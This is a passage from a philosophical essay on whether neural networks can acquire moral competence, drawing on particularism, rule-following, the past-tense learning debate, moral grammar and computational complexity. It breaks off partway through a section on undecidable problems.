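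Now add a hidden unit h that turns on only when an act is both pleasant and cruel. A threshold unit with a weight of 1 on each input and a bias of −1.5 will do this. If both features are present, its total is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, so it turns on. With only one present, the total is −0.5, and it stays off. The output unit then calculates

verdict = p − 2c − 2h

| Act | p | c | h | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
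| Harmless, no pleasure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless, with pleasure | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cruel, no pleasure | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Cruel, with pleasure | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

Pleasure raises the verdict on a harmless act from 0 to 1 and lowers the verdict on a cruel act from −2 to −3.

The same device can represent McDowell's silencing. Let r = 1 if someone in a building needs rescue and d = 1 if going in is dangerous, and let h now turn on when both are 1. The verdict on going in is 3r − 2d + 2h. If nobody needs rescue, danger lowers the verdict from 0 to −2. If somebody does, the verdict is 3 whether or not going in is dangerous.

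Holism is therefore no objection to networks as such, since a network with hidden units can represent a reason that counts for an act in one case and against it in another. But the example does not show that training would find the right hidden units, because I chose the weights by hand, already knowing which combination mattered. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A network with a hidden unit for every combination could store any set of verdicts, but it would only be a list. To learn from a few thousand cases, a network has to find something that many cases have in common.

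The example also doesn't show that morality lacks principles. "Pleasure counts in favour of an act unless the act is cruel, in which case it counts against the act" is a legitimate principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, generalists, who defend moral principles, point out that holism is compatible with principles of this sort. Kant arguably held that a person's happiness counts in favour of an act only when that happiness is consistent with the moral law, so whether happiness is a reason for an act depends on context in a regular way.

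Some generalists go further and deny that the reason varies at all. They would say that the real reasons are pleasure in something harmless (q), which always counts in favour, and pleasure in cruelty (s), which always counts against. The weighted sum q − 2c − s gives the same four verdicts as the network. In effect, the hidden unit has supplied a new description of the cases under which a weighted sum works again.

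Dancy objects to this way of saving fixed reasons. Suppose that having promised to do something is a reason to do it. Someone points out that it isn't a reason if the promised act is immoral, so the generalist adds "and the act is not immoral". Promises made under duress then require another clause. Dancy says the longer description is guaranteed to contain a reason but is not itself a reason. The absence of duress enables the promise to favour doing the act, without itself favouring it. This seems right as a point about explanation, but the arithmetic above does not distinguish a reason from an enabling condition. A network could produce the right verdicts whether Dancy or the generalist is right about the reasons.

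### Must moral cases share a pattern?

Particularists such as Dancy think that moral thought does not depend on principles. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenge particularists to explain how anyone learns moral words. They begin with how descriptive information changes our moral judgments. For example, we hear that someone broke a promise and think he acted wrongly. We then learn that he had to break it to save a life, and decide he acted rightly. Later we learn that many more people died as a result, and return to our first judgment.

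Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn words such as "right" and "wrong" from a finite number of cases and go on to apply them to new ones.
2. They can do this only if the cases have something in common that learners can pick up.
3. Moral words apply to acts because of what the acts are like, so what they have in common must be a pattern in their descriptive features.
4. There is therefore a pattern connecting descriptive features with right and wrong, contrary to particularism.

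The target of the argument is shapelessness, which Tsu explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) as the thesis that the acts to which a moral word correctly applies have no natural feature in common. Connectionists have a particular reason to worry about the argument, because if moral verdicts had no more pattern than randomly assigned answers, a network could memorise them but could not acquire moral know-how from them.

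Dancy had answered a similar charge in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999). He argued that even if we acquire moral concepts from instances, it doesn't follow that the instances must be similar in a way that only a generalist can accept. Elsewhere he compares moral competence with knowing the word "and". Competent speakers understand "two and two make four", "John and Mary lifted the boulder", and "And what do you think you are doing?", said to a child found downstairs at midnight. They know a range of contributions the word can make, and Dancy thinks these need no common core. Similarly, someone who understands cruelty knows a range of differences it can make to what one should do. She learns from past cases what to look for. If cruelty mattered in those cases, it may well matter in a new one, but she has to check whether it does.

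This answer explains why learning from cases does not require a rule of the form "it mattered there, so it must matter here", but it explains less about how learners get from old cases to new ones. *John Dewey and the Possibility of Particularist Moral Education* criticises Dancy for relying on a successful moral education without giving an account of one. Churchland's theory could fill the gap, since it describes how repeated correction shapes a capacity to respond to new cases. But the two views are hard to combine, because Churchland explains recognition by closeness to a prototype, whereas Dancy says that competence need not depend on similarity to any central case. A network that learned several separate regions for cruelty would fit Dancy's view better than one that learned a single average.

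Dancy has suggested that neural networks can show how people might classify situations without principles. Guarini, in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, uses networks trained on moral cases to raise doubts about this suggestion. He also introduces the idea of a surveyable standard, one whose length and complexity are limited. Whether networks help the particularist depends largely on whether a principle has to be surveyable.

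Suppose a network with a billion weights gave the right verdict on every moral case. Its weights would amount to a finite formula connecting descriptive inputs with verdicts, so in one sense they would codify morality. Particularists who say no finite formula can codify morality must predict that every such network will eventually get a case wrong. They must predict the same of every human being, since a brain is finite too. Some particularists accept such a limit and treat moral wisdom as a broad skill that can fail in utterly novel circumstances.

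But a formula with a billion terms would not be a principle in the sense that matters to most moral philosophers. Nobody could use it as a guide, teach it to a child, or appeal to it in an argument, and it might not explain why acts are right or wrong. Both sides agree that an enormous list pairing every possible situation with its moral status would not be a set of principles, because it would include irrelevant details and explain nothing. A network's formula would be shorter than that list but might have the same faults. By contrast, anyone can read a principle off the four-verdict network above. If researchers could give a similarly short account of what the larger network had learned, generalists would have the kind of principle they were looking for.

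The argument from learning therefore shows that there is some pattern, at least across the cases that people judge reliably, but not that the pattern is short enough to state. Tsu defends shapelessness more directly and concludes that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling argument against it. A connectionist does not need to defend shapelessness. She can accept that there is a descriptive pattern and say that people know it only by being able to respond to it.

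### Going on in the same way

Even if there is a pattern to learn, a finite set of examples never determines which one it is. McDowell discusses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008. He thinks he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1000 fits both the rule we had in mind and a rule that changes at 1000.

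A network can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the example of pleasure and cruelty has a third input, a, which is 1 if there is an audience. In the training cases, every act that is both pleasant and cruel has an audience, and every other act is private. Network A has the original hidden unit, which turns on when an act is pleasant and cruel. Network B's hidden unit turns on when an act is pleasant and has an audience. Both networks subtract 2 from p − 2c when the hidden unit is on.

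| Case | p | c | a | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training cases* | | | | | |
| Dull chore at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet game of cards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cold insult in private | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Public tormenting for fun | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| *New cases* | | | | | |
| Village concert | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Secret tormenting for fun | 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

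The two networks give the same outputs on the training cases, but Network B then classifies the concert as wrong and rates it no better than tormenting someone in secret. A trainer could correct this by adding a concert to the training set, but some other accidental feature might cause an error in a later case.

Human children also learn from a limited number of examples, but they go wrong like this less often than we might expect. McDowell's explanation is that teaching works against a background of common human nature and a shared form of life. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who says that people follow one another's use of words because they share interests, feelings, a sense of humour, and a sense of what is outrageous or what counts as a rebuke. McDowell thinks it would not help to say that children grasp the rule behind the examples. If the teacher never states a universal rule, the child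 would have to guess it from the same few cases, in what he calls "a leap of divination".

One objection is that networks learn from examples without the background a child has. A child who learns what humiliation is has usually felt it, and she already cares whether people laugh at her. Without that background, a network may extend the examples in ways that would never occur to a child. The risk is real, but the objection does not show that a network must fail, because training cases can rule out mistaken patterns and a network's design also influences how it generalises. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the human background a learner needs and whether training can supply some of it.

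McDowell's argument also implies that, whatever experiments show, the mechanism behind a judgment does not make it correct. He allows that scientists might find a physiological mechanism that explains why someone will write 1002 after 1000, and might use it to predict what he will do. But the mechanism would not make 1002 the correct answer. Similarly, when Network B condemns the concert, it follows its weights exactly, and we have to rely on our own understanding of cruelty to call this a mistake. McDowell denies that this makes correctness an illusion, because he thinks even mathematical proof depends on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing.

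### Seeing what matters and being moved by it

The ability to detect a morally relevant feature does not by itself produce moral conduct. A bully at the dinner might notice the man's fixed smile as quickly as the guest did, and tell another joke. He is good at detecting humiliation because he enjoys it. A network modeling him could have the same hidden layer as one modeling the guest, but with the opposite sign on the weight from "humiliated" to "tell another joke".

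Many philosophers conclude that perception supplies only the facts and that a desire must supply the motivation. On this view, the bully and the guest see the same thing but want different things. McDowell replies that they do not see quite the same thing. The guest sees the man's humiliation as a reason to stop the joke, and someone who fully shared her view of the situation would act as she did. He thinks her concern can't be separated from this way of seeing, because nobody could say what she is concerned about without describing how she sees particular situations. When a person knows what she should do but fails to do it, McDowell follows Aristotle in saying that a contrary desire has clouded her appreciation of the situation.

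Churchland describes two patients whose injuries seem to separate these abilities. One, known as Boswell, had an infection that damaged both temporal lobes. He could not form new long-term memories or remember anything from more than 40 seconds earlier. The neurologists Antonio and Hanna Damasio found that he also could not see evil in pictures of violent or emotionally charged scenes, although his eyes and visual system worked normally. He missed the anger or fear in people's faces and cheerfully made up innocent explanations of what was happening.

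Boswell's case supports the claim that moral perception depends on trained recognition, since he could see the pictures but not what was wrong in them. It does not show that the brain has a separate system for detecting evil. The infection had damaged an area that helps people distinguish faces and read expressions, and he could no longer recognise film stars and presidents whose faces he had once known. Someone who can't tell that a face is frightened will misunderstand a threatening scene even if they have no specifically moral deficit.

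The other patient, EVR, was a respected accountant, devoted father and faithful husband. When he was in his mid-forties, surgeons successfully removed a tumour from the underside of his frontal lobes. His IQ was still 140 after the operation, but within six months he had lost his job through irresponsibility, made a series of damaging financial decisions and got divorced. He then briefly married a prostitute, who left him. Scans showed damage to the connections between his frontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in fear and anxiety. Churchland thinks EVR behaved this way because, although he could still reason about what to do, he no longer had the bodily and emotional reactions that normally restrain people's choices.

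EVR's life shows that intelligence is not enough for good conduct, though much of what went wrong was imprudent rather than immoral. It is harder to say which ability he had lost. An IQ test doesn't measure whether someone notices that he is hurting his wife, so EVR's score doesn't rule out that he had stopped seeing what mattered. If he could still describe such situations correctly and say what he ought to do, his case would count against the view that perception is enough for good conduct. McDowell could reply that someone can describe a situation correctly without fully appreciating it. But he explains failure by a contrary desire that clouds the person's view, whereas EVR seems to have lacked feelings that would have held him back. And if McDowell takes every failure to act as proof that the person did not fully appreciate the situation, no patient could provide evidence against his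 view.

A connectionist can accept either interpretation. Churchland's theory gives emotional reactions a role in perception and decision, and it includes training in behaviour as well as recognition. Churchland can say that EVR lost part of the trained system that turns recognition into action. An artificial network could lack that part entirely, since an engineer could train it to label humiliation perfectly without giving it any tendency to prevent humiliation.

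## What the comparison with language learning shows

English speakers pronounce "walked" with a final t sound, "jogged" with a d sound and "sweated" with an extra syllable, but few could explain what determines the ending. Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* gives a more surprising example, from the linguist Morris Halle. Someone who ends "Bach" with the German consonant knows that the past tense of a verb "to Bach" would end in a t sound, although no existing English word contains the German consonant. The dinner guest likewise does something complicated, gets it right in a case she has never met, and cannot say how.

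A connectionist can turn this resemblance into an argument:

1. Fluent speakers follow an intricate grammar that they cannot state.
2. A network can acquire this kind of competence from examples.
3. Moral competence is similar: it is intricate, people can state only part of it, and they extend it to new cases.
4. So complexity alone does not put moral competence beyond a network.

This conclusion counters the objection that morality is too complex for a pattern detector, but not the objection that moral reasoning is the wrong kind of task for one. It also does not show that children learn morality the way a network would. Showing that would require evidence about what children see and hear, and about the mistakes they make.

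Few people dispute the first premise, but people disagree about whether speakers apply tacit rules or have a mechanism whose behaviour merely fits a rule. For example, balls of wax that press against one another form the regular cells of a honeycomb, though no part of the comb contains a description of the pattern.

### A network learns the past tense

The honeycomb example comes from Rumelhart and McClelland's 1986 paper *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, which made the past tense the main test of the second premise. Children learn the past tense in three rough stages. At first they correctly use a few past forms, mostly common irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they add "-ed" to new verbs, including invented ones, and start saying "comed" or "camed" as well as "came". Over the next few years, the correct irregular forms replace these errors. In the middle stage,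 children seem to have discovered a rule and to be applying it too widely.

Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to reproduce these stages in a network that contained no rule. They split each verb into overlapping triples of sounds, so that "came" consists of (start, k, ay), (k, ay, m) and (ay, m, end). With 35 sounds, one unit per triple would require 35 × 35 × 35 = 42,875 units, even without the triples at the edges of words, so they used 460 input units that responded to broader features, such as a stop consonant followed by a vowel and then a nasal. Another 460 units represented the past tense in the same way. Each input connected directly to each output, with no hidden units, which makes 460 × 460 = 211,600 weights. Whenever an output unit was wrong, the training procedure raised or lowered the weights from all the active inputs by 1.

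Training began with ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and after ten rounds the network did well on all of them. The trainers then added 410 less common verbs, most of them regular, and ran 190 more rounds. For roughly the first 20 of these rounds, the network produced forms such as "comed" more strongly than the correct forms of the common irregular verbs, which had previously been stronger. The correct forms then recovered, and by the end the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

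A smaller network shows why this happened. Each of its inputs turns on one unit from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output repeats the first two and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception among the 18 possible inputs is 1-4-7, which stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pair, and after 20 exposures to each it got about 90 percent of the output units right. They then trained it on all 18. Because 17 of the 18 examples swapped 7 and 8, within ten rounds the network was wrongly making the swap for the exception too. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, including the exception.

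The harder test was a set of 86 verbs that the large network had never met. It could produce several candidate forms for each verb, and Rumelhart and McClelland counted those whose strength was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for the 72 regular verbs were:

| Candidates that reached the threshold | Verbs |
|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 |
| The correct form and at least one wrong form | 12 |
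| Only wrong forms | 6 |
| None | 6 |

Rumelhart and McClelland emphasise that the correct form reached the threshold for 60 of the 66 verbs that got any response. Pinker and Prince (1988) count every verb outside the first row as a failure, which makes 24 out of 72, or 33 percent. Both counts are accurate, and either way the network had learned more than a list. It produced "clung" for "cling" and "wept" for "weep", along with the regular forms. But its mistakes included "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured".

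Rumelhart and McClelland point out that young children also make mistakes. In a 1958 experiment by Jean Berko, children in kindergarten and first grade gave the regular past tense of invented verbs only 51 percent of the time. Pinker and Prince answer that such experiments underestimate what children know, and that children improve as they grow up. Adults can give the past tense of "soak", one of the six verbs for which the network had no answer.

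### Faults in one network and faults in all of them

Some of Pinker and Prince's criticisms concern how this network represented words. The Australian language Oykangand has the words "albal", meaning straight, and "albalbal", meaning ramrod straight. Both contain the same triples, so the network could not tell them apart. The network also received only the sounds of words. English speakers reject "he high-stuck the goalie" because the verb comes from a noun, and verbs made from nouns are regular. A learner has to know where the verb came from to apply that principle.

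Another criticism, which applies more widely, is that the network had nothing that stood for "any stem". The rule "add -ed to the stem" works whatever the stem sounds like, but the network responded only to particular features of sound, so it might give no clear answer for a verb that shared too few features with the training verbs. This is related to the objection that networks lack systematicity, which means that a mind able to think one thought can also think recombinations of its parts.

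Pinker and Prince also reject the network-based explanation of the middle stage. Only 20 percent of the network's first ten verbs were regular, compared with 80 percent of the full 420, and it began to produce forms like "comed" just after the trainers changed the mix. Rumelhart and McClelland concede that their training schedule exaggerates how abruptly a child's experience changes, though they note that children's vocabularies grow explosively at some point. The network's errors at this stage are therefore weak evidence that children learn as it did.

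A learner that forms explicit rules could make the same mistakes. Pinker and Prince sketch one that notices "tipped" and "walked", forms a narrow rule from each, and merges the two because both add a t sound. The strength of a candidate form depends on how well the verb fits the rule and how often the learner has met examples of the rule. With their illustrative numbers, "spoke" starts at 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 and "speaked" at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. After two more regular verbs, "speaked" rises to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and overtakes "spoke". We therefore cannot tell from errors like "speaked" whether the child has a rule or a set of weights.

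Later researchers looked for evidence that could decide between the two sides. McClelland and Patterson's *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections* sets out each side's predictions. Pinker and his colleagues expected children to acquire the regular ending suddenly and to apply it uniformly, whatever a verb sounds like or means. They also expected that brain damage could disrupt the rule system separately from the memory for irregular forms. Connectionists predicted the opposite on each point. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) think it is unclear who won. They add that the network's core ideas have spread through language research, which now pays much more attention to the statistics of what learners hear.

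The second premise no longer depends on the past-tense network. Large language models write long stretches of grammatical English, with correct past tenses and far more complicated constructions, and nobody has programmed the rules of English into them. But most of them are trained on far more text than any child hears. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, therefore limits the training text to at most 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence. On a standard test that pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones, the better entries pick the grammatical sentence in most pairs.

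Pinker and Prince also complained that the past-tense network could learn rules found in no human language. In 2025, Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested a small language model on a similar point, using twelve languages and scrambled versions of them. The model mostly found the real languages easier to learn, but it did not separate them perfectly from the impossible ones. Its preferences seem similar to those of human learners but weaker. The second premise is therefore well supported, but whether children learn grammar in the same way remains open.

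### Moral grammar

Other philosophers and psychologists have used the comparison with language to argue that much of morality is inborn. John Rawls suggested in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that describing our sense of justice is like describing a native speaker's sense of grammar. John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher, developed this suggestion into a theory of moral grammar, an inborn set of unconscious principles that generates moral judgments as a grammar generates sentences. *The liver and the moral organ* (Hauser, 2006) proposes a moral faculty that analyses the causes and intentions behind an act and classifies it as permissible or forbidden before emotion or conscious reasoning plays any part.

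The theory of moral grammar is modeled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, Chomsky held that the capacity for language and some basic features of grammar are innate, and that culture selects among the grammars these allow. Defenders of moral grammar similarly think that human nature limits the possible moralities and that each culture settles on one of them.

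Chomsky's main argument is the poverty of the stimulus. A child hears "The man is happy" and "Is the man happy?" and might conclude that questions move the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The man who is tall is happy" into "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children don't seem to make this mistake, and Chomsky thought they heard too few examples to learn to avoid it. He concluded that something inborn stops them from considering the wrong rule. Network B, which detected the presence of an audience instead of cruelty, had no such built-in constraint.

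Mikhail makes a similar argument about morality, relying largely on trolley cases. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say that she may divert it. In a second case, she can save the five only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path, and most people say that she may not. The number of deaths is the same in both cases, so something other than a count of deaths must produce the judgments, and many people cannot say what it is.

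Physical contact might explain the difference, so Mikhail also used a pair of cases in which the bystander only throws a switch, diverting the trolley onto a loop that leads back to the five. In one version, the body of a heavy man on the loop stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object stops it, but a man standing in front of the object dies. People are more willing to permit the second. Mikhail explains that they unconsciously distinguish a death that serves as a means from one that is a side effect. Since nobody teaches children this distinction, he thinks they must be born with at least part of it.

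The trolley cases strongly support the third premise of the connectionist's argument, because they show that people apply an intricate distinction to strange new situations without being able to state it. They are weaker evidence that the distinction is inborn, because the people who answer these questions are mostly adults, who have had decades to learn from other cases that using someone is worse than harming them as a side effect.

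Evidence from infants and from many societies bears more directly on what is inborn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment in which Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a puppet trying to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down, and the babies preferred to reach for the helper. An abstract from Georgetown University's *Cognitive Science and Morality Workshop* reports that several hundred jurisdictions have much the same detailed prohibition of homicide. But a preference for helpers doesn't show that babies grasp the difference between means and side effects. And many societies could have arrived at similar laws through experience, because unrestricted killing causes problems in any society.

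A moral grammar also has to account for variation in moral judgments. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, how much weight people give to intentions versus outcomes seems to depend on the context, the person and perhaps the culture. Mikhail and Hauser could treat this weighting as a setting that varies by culture, as word order varies between languages. But the more settings they allow, the less the inborn part of the grammar explains.

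Joshua Knobe's work raises a different difficulty. In one of his stories, a company chairman approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will harm the environment. In another version, he knows that it will help the environment but again cares only about profit. Of those who read the first version, 82 percent said that he harmed the environment intentionally, while 77 percent of those who read the second said that he did not help it intentionally. On Hauser's model, people work out the intentions before reaching a verdict, but Knobe's results suggest that a judgment about whether an effect is bad can influence what people say about the intention. A recurrent network could allow influence in both directions, though so could a revised moral grammar.

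### Learning moral rules from examples

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that children have plenty of moral experience to learn from. Parents rarely correct a small child's grammar, but they often tell her not to hit, ask her how her brother feels, and send her out of the room when she misbehaves. Prinz thinks this emotional training, together with general abilities to learn and to imagine other people's feelings, can explain moral judgment without an inborn moral faculty.

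Kim Sterelny, another philosopher, accepts that evolution prepared human beings for moral life but rejects the comparison with grammar. He points out that adults make social skills easier for children to learn, for example by telling stories, supervising games and discussing what went wrong. People also state and debate many of their moral norms, whereas hardly anyone states the principles of syntax. He thinks moral intuitions may depend on learned examples, which puts him much closer to Churchland than to Mikhail on this point. However, his observation about debate also means that moral learners can use language to help them learn, which a child learning her first words cannot do.

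Prinz and Sterelny argue that children get plenty of evidence. Shaun Nichols, a philosopher who runs psychological experiments, argues that they could also learn a lot from very little of it. He asks why people usually learn rules against doing something rather than rules requiring them to prevent it. An invented example shows how statistical evidence could teach the difference. A nursery has a rule about toys on a high shelf, and a new child must work it out from what the teacher scolds children for. Of 40 equally common kinds of incident, 10 involve a child putting a toy on the shelf and 30 involve a child leaving a toy that someone else put there. A narrow rule forbids only the first 10, while a wide rule forbids all 40.

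Suppose the new child sees three scoldings, all for putting a toy on the shelf. If the narrow rule is in force, every scolding will be of this kind. If the wide rule is in force and the teacher scolds offenders at random, the chance of three in a row is

1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64

A child who at first thought the two rules equally likely should now think the narrow one 64 times as likely as the other, which gives it a probability of about 98 percent. She can infer that leaving a toy on the shelf is allowed, even though nobody has told her so, because she would expect to have seen a scolding for it by now if it were forbidden.

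Nichols and his colleagues tested this idea by giving adults sample violations of unfamiliar rules. When every sample showed someone bringing about a result, people tended to conclude that the rule prohibited only bringing it about, but they extended the rule to allowing the result when some samples showed people doing that. Adults can therefore learn this distinction from a few examples, and if children can do so too, the poverty of the stimulus is a weaker argument for an inborn moral grammar.

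The results only partly support Churchland. Nichols thinks people who learn this way end up with rules, and his explanation requires them to be able to consider both the narrow rule and the wide one already. A defender of moral grammar could say that this ability is inborn. A connectionist would have to show that a network can make the same inference without first having a list of candidate rules.

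If Mikhail is right that moral grammar is inborn, that would count against the claim that children learn morality from examples alone. The modest conclusion that a network could have a competence of the same complexity would still hold. Evolution might have set some of the brain's connections before a child learns anything, and engineers can likewise choose a network's starting weights.

### When a whole community is wrong

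Grammar and morality differ in what makes a judgment correct. In the 1920s Americans began to say "broadcasted" and "joy-rided", and purists told them to say "broadcast" and "joy-rode". But whichever forms English speakers settled on would be correct English. An individual can make grammatical mistakes, but it is hard to see how a whole community could be wrong about the grammar of its own language.

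A whole community can be wrong about slavery. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, note that societies which once accepted slavery and torture now prohibit both, and that young people still challenge their elders' moral views. If a community's settled practice determined what was right, as it does in language, the first abolitionist in a slave-owning town would have been making a mistake, like a child who says "comed". She would have become right only when enough of her neighbours agreed with her. Some relativists may accept this consequence, but everyone else has a reason to reject the comparison in this respect.

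Rawls noticed a related difference. When people see the principles behind their moral judgments, they may dislike the principles and change the judgments. By contrast, nobody expects a theory of English grammar to change which sentences sound right to English speakers. Linguists can therefore treat speakers' settled judgments as their data, but moral philosophers have to allow that some settled moral judgments are wrong.

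This matters for the second premise as well as the third. Trainers can use ordinary English as the target when they want a network to learn English, but if they use a community's moral verdicts as the target, they will teach the network that community's mistakes, and it will count as successful when it reproduces them.

The past-tense network suggests how a learner might come to disagree with its teachers. For a while it favoured "comed" over "came", even though every correction for that verb supported "came", because most other verbs add "-ed". Similarly, a child might be taught that nobody may beat people, sell them or take away their children, unless those people are slaves. If she extends the general pattern to slaves, she generalises as the network did, but she is right where the network was wrong. However, the network returned to "came" as training continued, and a town that keeps correcting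 its children can teach them its exceptions too. The network's weights do not distinguish exceptions that are prejudices from those that are merely irregular verbs.

### Moral progress and scientific progress

Churchland thinks that communities can correct such errors over time, as scientists do. Churchland (1998) describes moral progress as a slow change in the prototypes that adults teach their children. People revise their prototypes after living with the results, which are often painful. Legislatures, courts and bodies of case law preserve this experience for much longer than a lifetime, and together they make possible a moral understanding that no individual could reach alone.

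Churchland considers the obvious objection that scientists study a world that exists independently of them, whereas human beings create their own laws and customs. He replies that both activities have a fixed part and a changeable part. Engineers build new things using laws of nature that scientists cannot change, and reformers can likewise build new institutions around a basic human nature they cannot change. He says a prosperous city is a success of both kinds.

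Owen Flanagan, a philosopher who shares much of Churchland's view of moral skill, doubts that moral consciousness makes much genuine progress. As Churchland reports his view, moral change meanders without direction in response to local economic and social conditions. Someone who agreed with Flanagan might say that people turned against slavery when their economies no longer depended on it. Later generations would regard the change as an improvement because they judge it by the standards it gave them.

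Churchland answers that moral and scientific thinking use the same brain mechanisms, and he finds no significant difference between the institutions that manage them. He concludes that moral progress is no less possible or likely than scientific progress. He adds that moral progress must have happened, since the Vatican no longer threatens people with instruments of torture.

Churchland makes a similar reply to Alasdair MacIntyre, who thinks that moral life has declined since the Enlightenment because people no longer share the close communities in which virtues develop. He points out that astrologers, alchemists and physicians who believed in the four humours also once shared a unified set of practices. Modern science is more fragmented, and few people want the old unity back. He values the Enlightenment less for any particular moral theory than for the institutions it created for comparing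 and criticising ways of life.

The reply to MacIntyre is better than the reply to Flanagan. Shared brain mechanisms show that people are capable of moral learning, but the same mechanisms allow someone to become an expert astrologer. Progress also depends on feedback. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse on the wrong day will find out whether he wants to or not, but a slave-owning society can stay profitable for centuries, and those who suffer most from its mistakes may have no way to make their experience known to the courts or the legislature. In *Moral conflict and moral reasoning*, Churchland himself calls the analogy with science "optimistic".

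His emphasis on institutions suggests a better answer to Flanagan. If moral change is partly a kind of learning, and not only a meander, societies that let their victims testify, publish and vote should discover and correct more of their mistakes than societies that don't. Historians could look for this difference, although they would still need some agreement about which changes were corrections.

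A network could learn an intricate moral code from examples whether or not Flanagan is right. But knowing how one's neighbours judge is enough for moral know-how only if the neighbours are right, whereas knowing how English speakers talk is enough for knowing English grammar. Someone who has perfectly mastered the code of a slave-owning town, for example, does not have moral know-how.

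## The objection that pattern detectors cannot reason morally

Someone who has mastered the code of a slave-owning town might still come to see that the code is wrong. Critics of connectionism think she would have to reason her way to that conclusion, and that a network could not do the same. Their objection has this form:

1. Moral competence requires moral reasoning.
2. Moral reasoning requires a certain ability, X.
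3. A pattern detector cannot have X.
4. So a pattern detector cannot be morally competent.

The first premise is doubtful if "moral competence" means know-how, since the dinner guest may have helped the humiliated man without drawing any inference. But a person who could never draw one would cope badly with unfamiliar problems, so the premise is worth granting for the sake of argument. The objection then succeeds only if X is something that people need for moral reasoning and that networks cannot have. Critics have proposed that X is the ability to handle many interacting considerations, solve undecidable problems, think structured thoughts, or act for reasons.

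### Many interacting considerations

A woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home has to think about his health, his wishes, her job, her brother's feelings and the cost. Each of these may change how much the others matter. Hidden units can represent such interactions, but a real problem may have too many for them to represent.

Computer scientists distinguish problems that are merely complicated from problems that are intractable. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, explains the difference with a salad bar. A diner who takes every ingredient she likes on its own makes one decision per ingredient, so 30 ingredients take 30 decisions. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple can each be delicious and still taste terrible together. To be sure of the best salad, she has to consider every combination, and 30 ingredients allow

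2^30 − 1 = 1,073,741,823

of them. At one per second, that takes about 34 years, and each extra ingredient roughly doubles the time. At a billion per second, 50 ingredients take 13 days and 60 take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, which is the figure for one salad per second.)

A problem is tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, n, such as n² or n³. It is intractable if the number grows faster, for example by doubling with each added item. Filling in a tax return with 400 boxes is complicated but tractable, whereas making the perfect salad is intractable even though anyone can understand the problem.

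The woman does not have to consider every possible combination of facts about fathers, because she has one father and one set of facts. A network with 30 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output needs only

(30 × 100) + 100 = 3,100

multiplications to judge a case, whichever way its weights make the inputs interact. Tasting one salad is likewise quick, although finding the best one is slow.

Intractability becomes a problem when someone has to find the best course of action. If she can choose any combination of n actions, she has about 2^n plans to compare. If she will do all of them and the order matters, she has n! plans, which is 3,628,800 for ten actions and about 1.3 trillion for fifteen. Stenseke surveys similar results for predicting consequences, anticipating what other people will do, and learning. He concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible" and adds that in many cases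 even getting close to the best answer is intractable.

These limits also apply to programs that follow explicit moral rules, because computer scientists expect the same problems to be intractable on every reasonable model of computation. Stenseke thinks the limits apply to human beings too if the mind is computational. He proposes that theories of human moral thinking should describe people as using only tractable methods, and that a moral theory meant to guide action should not require calculations that nobody could finish.

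Even a critic who denies that the mind is computational has to admit that people don't compare a trillion plans before making a moral decision. They rely on experience and rules of thumb, and they settle for a plan that is good enough. Moral reasoning therefore requires weighing a manageable number of interacting considerations rather than optimising perfectly, and a network with the right weights can do this.

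It may still be hard to find those weights. Stenseke reports a result about the threshold unit, the simplest network. If some set of weights classifies every training case correctly, an algorithm can find it in a tractable number of steps. If no set does, perhaps because the people who labelled the cases disagreed, then finding the weights that make the fewest mistakes is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a tractable method. Moral labels are usually disputed in this way. But the result concerns the worst case and the best possible weights, and Stenseke notes that large networks often learn much better in practice than anyone can explain in theory. The result is a reason to expect networks to make mistakes, as people do, but not to think that they can't weigh considerations at all.

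### Undecidable problems

An undecidable problem is worse than an intractable one, because no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case, however long it runs. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever is undecidable. Suppose a program called Checker could always determine this. Someone could then write a program called Contrary, which uses Checker to predict what a program will do when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. If Checker predicts that Contrary will stop when given its own code, Contrary runs forever, and if Checker predicts that it will run forever, it stops. Checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

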